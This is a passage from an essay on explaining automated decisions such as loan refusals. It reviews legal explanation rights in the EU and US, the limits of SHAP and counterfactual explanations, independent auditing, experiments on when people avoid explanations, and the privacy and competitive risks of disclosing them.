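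A list of top features could count as the "main elements" of a decision, but it would not describe the system's role, such as whether the employee could depart from the score or ever did. That information may be more useful for an appeal than the features, because an applicant who learns that employees confirm every score can argue that no person considered the case.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation must enable people to recognise a breach of the law, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to the authorities. It asks for official guidelines under which companies would explain significant decisions unprompted and give reasons whenever they refused to explain. These are good proposals for making explanations easier to get. But BEUC also expects companies to disclose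 their own violations, where their conflict of interest is greatest. A bank that knows its data is biased is unlikely to say so in a letter to the person it refused.

### Notices of refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have for decades required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. These must be the specific principal reasons, so "You did not reach our minimum score" is too vague. According to the official commentary on the rule, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against them. For example, the notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

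A short list of top features is therefore close to what American law requires, provided that the lender actually scored those features and the list includes every principal reason. This makes faithfulness a legal matter, because a lender whose explanation method identifies the wrong feature has given a false reason, even if it sounds plausible.

The commentary still allows some choice. It accepts several ways of selecting the reasons, including a comparison with people who only just passed and a comparison with all applicants. Suppose a refused applicant gets 25 points for income and 10 for savings:

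| | Income | Savings | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 25 | 10 | |
| Average of those who just passed | 32 | 20 | Savings (10 points) |
| Average of all applicants | 50 | 18 | Income (25 points) |

Both methods are acceptable, but they put different reasons first. A lender whose model has two features would probably name both, but when the model has fifty, the comparison group can determine which four the applicant sees.

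The notice is of limited use for an appeal, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't oblige the lender to reconsider. But it can help an applicant find mistakes in a credit report. If the refusal was based on one, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles the applicant to a free copy and lets them dispute errors. Someone who reads "missed payments" and has never missed one knows which error to look for. Ben, however, can't tell from the word "savings" alone whether he needs $2,500 or $25,000.

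### Are imperfect reasons better than none?

Some critics think post hoc explanations cannot support a challenge to a decision at all. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that a person can contest a decision only if they can examine the reasoning behind it and identify a specific point of disagreement. LIME and SHAP approximate the model by a separate procedure, so someone who disputes their output is disputing the approximation, not the model. Leonelli also objects that nearly identical cases can receive very different explanations, and considers this worse than no explanation because it looks like transparency.

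BEUC takes the opposite view and calls an explanation the minimum that people need to detect mistakes and seek redress. Neither BEUC nor Bordt and colleagues measured whether people who receive explanations appeal more often or more successfully, so the disagreement is mostly about principle. Asking what the person wants to do makes it easier to resolve.

An explanation is most useful for correcting a factual error. Suppose the bank has recorded Anna's savings as zero and tells her that low savings were the main reason for her refusal. She can send a bank statement. Whether SHAP would have ranked savings first or second doesn't matter much, as long as the explanation includes them. Leonelli's objection matters little here, because Anna is disputing an entry in her file, not how the model used it. A copy of her data, which she has a right to under the GDPR, would be at least as useful, but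 with the explanation she knows which entry to check first.

Someone who wants to qualify next time needs a more precise explanation. If the bank tells Ben that $25,000 in savings would have been enough, he can rely on that only while the bank keeps using the same model. Saving the money might take him three years, and by then the bank may have trained a new one. In the German data, more than half of one person's counterfactuals failed when the researchers switched to a different type of model, which suggests that the problem is serious. The bank could solve it by promising to honour its statement for a fixed period, which would also give it a reason to get the statement right.

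An explanation is least useful for proving discrimination. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of why the bank's model refused Ben would cover only his case, and a court usually needs to know how the bank treats other people like him. The bank also has the strongest incentive to explain selectively when it might lose a lawsuit.

A bad explanation can still become evidence. The information the agency gave CK was useless as an account of its method, but it committed the agency to a version of events. The Austrian court compared that version with the refusal and found clear signs that it was contrary to the facts. If the agency had been free to say nothing, the court would have had no contradiction to find. This is a good reason to keep a duty to explain, even if one accepts most of what Bordt and colleagues say about the quality of the explanations.

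### Testing the model instead

Bordt and colleagues would rather have an independent examiner test the model. Even to check whether the company's explanations are related to its decisions at all, the examiner must be able to submit made-up applications and see the results. They argue that once she can do that, she no longer needs the explanations, because she can look for discrimination directly with a dataset she chooses.

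For example, she could submit 1,000 applications twice, changing only the postcode the second time, and count how many decisions change. She could also compare approval rates between groups among people known to have repaid their loans. If the model approves 90 out of 100 reliable borrowers in one group and 70 out of 100 in another, the bank needs to justify the difference, even if its letters give income and savings as the reasons for refusal.

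Bordt and colleagues call the explanations useless at this point, which goes a little too far because, as earlier sections showed, an explanation can suggest what to test. They concede that the examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, but consider it important that she designs them and not the company. So their real objection is to the company choosing the explanation. An examiner could run SHAP herself, with a comparison group she considers fair, and then check the result by experiment.

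An examiner with the source code and training data can check whether the company applied its explanation method properly, retrain the model with other settings and generate alternative explanations. She still couldn't prove that any one explanation is correct, or that the company should have trained a different model that works equally well. The work would also take a lot of staff and money. Bordt and colleagues leave open how many legal questions an examiner could settle just by querying a model.

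European authorities are gaining some of these powers. Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office can appoint outside experts, order companies to provide access to their systems, and fine those that supply misleading information. But its new role mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into very large online platforms. The text from the Council of the European Union largely excludes systems provided by financial institutions, so applicants for bank loans will depend on national authorities. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents the Act requires companies to keep, but these are less useful than access to the model because the company wrote them.

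An interpretable model would need no separate explanation, so the bank could not choose among several. If the bank published a short list of rules, Ben could apply them to his own data and check whether the bank had followed them. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. The bank would also still choose the rules. Leonelli proposes using a language model to read the application and a Bayesian network to do the reasoning. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as income and residency, with explicit probabilities for how they affect one another. An applicant for a state benefit could then object to a particular link in the diagram. This design is untested, and Leonelli describes the step that translates free text into the network's variables as unsolved. If the language model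 misread the application, the result would be based on wrong facts even if the diagram were correct.

Independent testing can miss errors in individual cases because it examines the model. An audit could find that a bank treats all groups alike while Anna's savings are still recorded as zero. She needs her data, a reason she can check and someone at the bank who can change the decision. A bank could give people like Ben and Anna some of the examiner's access by letting them try different figures on its website and see the new result. They could then choose which changes to explore instead of accepting the one the bank selected. Many companies would resist this, partly because it would make their models easier to copy or game.

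## When are explanations unwelcome?

Some explanations aren't worth the time it takes to read them, and some contain information people would rather not know. Others do harm when a company discloses them, for example by exposing customers' data. Each drawback affects only some people, so a loan officer may have no use for an explanation that the applicant or the model's developer badly needs.

### Not worth the time

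In *Are explanations always important?*, Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012) had 14 people keep a two-week diary about low-cost intelligent systems they used in daily life. The participants wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries. In separate interviews, 21 people tended to feel that looking at an explanation would take more effort than the likely benefit justified.

The 7% is a share of occasions, not of people. If each entry stood for one use, someone who used such a system ten times a day would still want about five explanations a week. The figure also comes from low-stakes everyday tools, so it is weak evidence about loans or medical diagnoses.

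Surveys find much more demand for explanations. Weber, Hußmann and Eiband (2021), in *Quantifying the Demand for Explainability*, asked 212 people to rate statements such as "The system should justify its decisions and its output" from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.6 for intelligent systems that people already used, such as search engines and online shops, and 4.3 for less familiar ones, such as self-driving cars and predictive policing. Ratings for ordinary software did not differ significantly from those for the familiar intelligent systems.

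People can easily agree in a survey that a system should explain itself, whereas a diary entry is about a particular moment when they are busy with something else. Many survey participants also had concerns that post hoc explanations rarely address. They raised data protection and privacy 42 times, but they could not learn what the company does with their data from a list of the features behind one search result.

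Demand for explanations may also depend on whether a system does what people expect. In *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* (2026), Yuan Sun and colleagues tested this with 227 people and a fictitious dating site. According to Penn State's *To explain or not?*, the site told participants to expect five "Top Picks" and then showed them two, five or ten. It also gave them a detailed explanation of its matching algorithm, a brief one or none.

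When participants got the promised five, a brief explanation worked better than a detailed one. When they got only two, a detailed explanation increased their trust and sense of understanding. For those who got ten, the paper's abstract reports that detail also helped, but Penn State reports that a simple explanation was enough. The abstract covers trust and understanding, not how often people asked for more information, so it is only indirect evidence that people want more explanation when something surprises them, though that seems plausible.

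Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, apply Sharot and Sunstein's general theory of information seeking. According to this theory, people consider whether information will help them act, how it will make them feel and whether it will improve their understanding. They ignore information they expect to have none of these effects, and may avoid information they expect to upset them.

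Beretta and Rinzivillo offer no new data, but the theory fits a result in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021). People preferred a ranking of the important features to a counterfactual explanation when a loan was approved, but had no clear preference when it was refused. Someone whose loan was approved has little reason to ask what would have changed the decision.

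People have to judge an explanation's worth before they have read it, so they can underestimate or overestimate it. Someone who trusts a system because it is usually right may skip an explanation that would have revealed a mistake. Someone else may keep asking a forecasting tool why it predicts a bad outcome that they cannot influence.

Some people seem more comfortable with an AI that gives no explanations. In *The Drawback of Insight*, Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024) showed 225 people blurred pictures with labels from a simulated AI. Participants who were less at ease with technology, or who scored higher for neuroticism, agreed with the labels more when no explanation was given. Pias and colleagues advise against giving such users explanations. But a fifth of the labels were wrong, so more agreement was not necessarily better.

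### Loan officers who would rather not know

People also avoid explanations that would force them into an awkward choice. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had online participants act as loan officers for a private American lender and decide on real loans of $10,000. There were 2,512 participants, according to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026). Each saw details such as income, race, gender and family size for two unemployed borrowers who needed money for living expenses. An AI estimated one borrower's risk of default at below 10% and the other's at above 90%. Participants could approve both loans or only the one the AI recommended.

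According to Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50. The others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid, so their interests matched the lender's.

Chan (2025), in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, set out the conditions in advance. Some participants always saw an explanation, some never did, and the rest could choose. Among those who could choose, some received no hint about the contents, some a hint that the AI might use financial factors, and some a hint that it might use demographics. There were three versions of the explanation:

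- a vague description of how a neural network predicts risk
- the same description with SHAP values for the borrower's finances
- the same description with SHAP values for finances, race and gender

In a control condition, odd or even phone numbers took the place of race and gender.

According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment asked for the scores more often than others, but were 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. This gap was about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness, and it almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones.

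An explanation could cost these participants money. When it showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, people were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally, which meant lending to someone with a predicted default risk above 90%. Altiorem gives the relative increase as 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. A participant who never saw the explanation could follow the AI, protect the bonus and feel no obligation to object, which economists call moral wiggle room.

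Other people did not accept ignorance as an excuse. Participants could give up a little of their own money to reduce someone else's bonus. They took away 13.3% of the earnings of participants who were paid based on repayment and had accepted biased recommendations. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered.

However, the bonus accounts for only a small part of the avoidance. More than half of the participants skipped the explanation, and tying pay to repayment changed that share by about nine points. The others who skipped it may have thought it not worth reading, or felt uneasy about it even with no money at stake. Professional loan officers could also behave differently from online participants with a dollar at stake. They may have more to gain from repayment, but they are also accountable for discrimination.

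Developers can face a similar conflict of interest. A team that earns a bonus for releasing a model on time has a reason not to check whether the model relies on race. Chan did not study developers, but the experiment is a good argument for requiring such checks during testing.

People also undervalue explanations when there is nothing uncomfortable to discover. In a second experiment, participants had to predict whether a borrower had repaid a loan that an AI had labelled high-risk. The borrower had a two-year gap in employment, and participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason for the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate.

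This made the explanation more valuable. If the gap was the reason for the label, the AI had probably overestimated the risk, but if the reason was something else, the warning was still valid. Suppose each case occurs half the time, and 80% of borrowers repay in the first but only 10% in the second. Without the explanation, a participant does best by always predicting default, which is right 55% of the time. The explanation can raise this to 85%.

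Yet participants were willing to pay 25.6% less for an explanation after they learned about the certificate. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only among those whom the experiment guided through this reasoning. Perhaps the others felt they now knew enough. Low demand for an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it is useless.

### What an explanation can give away

An explanation can reveal more than its recipient needs to know. Hall and colleagues cite research showing that explanations make it easier for attackers to extract sensitive training data. A model often responds differently to cases it was trained on, and an explanation describes that response in more detail than a score does. Training-point ranking is the clearest example. It points to other borrowers' records, so a bank could show it to its own engineers but hardly to an applicant.

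Explanations can also help a competitor copy a model. An attribution for 20 features adds 20 numbers to the single score, so the competitor learns more from each query. Even one explanation could reveal a trade secret if it included an unusual feature that a lender had found useful.

Customers may use explanations to game a score. If the bank tells Ben that $25,000 in savings would have been enough, he could save the money, which would make him a safer borrower. Or he could borrow it from a relative for a week to improve his bank statement, which would raise his score without making him more likely to repay.

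People can most easily game features that they can change without changing what the model is meant to predict, and spurious signals are the extreme case. If a bank is afraid to reveal a feature because applicants would exploit it, its developers should ask whether the model should use that feature at all. Fraud detection is an exception, because even a well-founded signal can stop working once fraudsters know about it.

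It is unclear how often disclosure causes such losses. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, knew of no research showing that explanations had led to copying, attacks or the loss of a firm's intangible assets. Companies have reason to keep quiet about such losses, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that explanations are safe. But it does justify asking a company that cites trade secrets what a particular explanation would reveal.

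Secrecy has drawbacks for other people too. Hall and colleagues point out that explanation methods can help outsiders expose errors and bias in a proprietary model, and can help its owner test how well the model resists theft.

### An economic case against full explanation

Mohammadi and colleagues leave out all these risks and still conclude that full explanations can make customers worse off. In their mathematical model, two firms sell an AI-based product such as a loan. Apart from a constant, a customer's benefit from buying from firm i is

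θ·qᵢ − pᵢ − t·(1 − ξᵢ)·|x − eᵢ|

Here q is the product's quality, p is its price and θ is how much this customer values quality. The last term is the customer's loss from an unsatisfactory explanation. It depends on the distance between the kind of explanation that suits the customer (x) and the kind the firm offers (e), and on how much customers mind a mismatch (t). The explanation level ξ runs from 0 for no explanation to 1 for a full one, which suits everybody.

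In the model, explanations cost nothing to provide, customers always prefer more of them, and explaining a decision does not make the AI less accurate. Every customer buys from one of the two firms. Quality q costs a firm β·q², and each firm chooses its quality and price to maximise its profit. The policymaker wants to maximise the sum of profits and customer benefits.

The firms compete less when their explanations differ. If they offer opposite kinds of explanation and equal quality, competition lowers the price to t × (1 − ξ), where ξ is the fraction explained. With t = 1, the price is 0.5 when the firms explain half and 0.1 when they explain nine tenths. At full explanation the price is zero, and the firms cannot recover what they spent on quality. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that both may leave the market, leaving customers with nothing to buy.

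Falling prices benefit customers until the firms leave, so the harm depends entirely on their departure. The formula gives reason to doubt that they would leave. At full explanation its last term is zero, so t no longer affects what anyone buys, and the firms could still compete by offering different qualities. In the paper's own results for that kind of market, both firms make a profit, 4/(81β) for the higher-quality firm and 2/(81β) for the other. The paper rules out this outcome when β × t is above 4/9, but it is hard to see why t should still matter.

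The assumptions also exclude the people who need explanations most, because every customer gets the product and nobody is in Ben's position. Explanations matter in this model only because customers enjoy them, so a false one would please them as much as a faithful one. No explanation in the model can help anyone correct an error or expose discrimination.

Even on these assumptions, a policymaker who requires the right level of explanation usually increases total welfare, and never reduces it, compared with leaving explanations optional. That level may be close to full explanation. In one type of unregulated market, firms would choose a level of 1 − 1/(36βt), which is 97% when β × t is 1. *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, the version published in *Marketing Science* in 2025, assumes a policymaker who considers only customers' benefit. It again finds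 that firms may choose partial explanations without regulation. The model is a reason to consider how explanations affect competition, but it does little to justify withholding an explanation from someone the bank has refused.

### Offering explanations on request

Explanations given only on request work well for people who are short of time. They can usually ignore the offer and ask for an explanation when a result surprises them. For instance, a short explanation with an option to see more would suit the dating site's users, whether they got five matches or two.

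Explaining a model only on request works badly when the people who can ask have a reason not to. A lender that wants to know whether its model treats applicants fairly should not leave the question to loan officers whose bonuses depend on repayment. Altiorem mentions targeted legal requirements and access for auditors as possible remedies. Access for auditors seems more direct, because auditors have no bonus to protect, while a loan officer can close a compulsory explanation without reading it.

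People may also not ask for an explanation because they don't know anything is wrong. Anna, whose savings the bank recorded as zero, may assume her income was too low and never request the explanation that would reveal the error. This supports BEUC's proposal that companies explain significant decisions without being asked.

The number of requests for explanations is a poor guide to which outputs developers should investigate. Users mostly ask about results that surprise them, so they would seldom ask about a right answer that the model reached for the wrong reasons. To explain an old decision faithfully, a developer needs the same version of the model and the same input, so the company has to keep both, which creates a privacy risk.

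The risk of disclosing explanations depends on who receives them and how many they can get. Engineers who already have the model and its training data learn few secrets from an explanation, so the risk of copying or gaming is no argument against using explanations for debugging. Applicants need to know only about their own case, so a bank that lets them try different figures on its website can limit the number of attempts. Ten a month would be plenty for an applicant but far too few for a competitor trying to copy a neural network.
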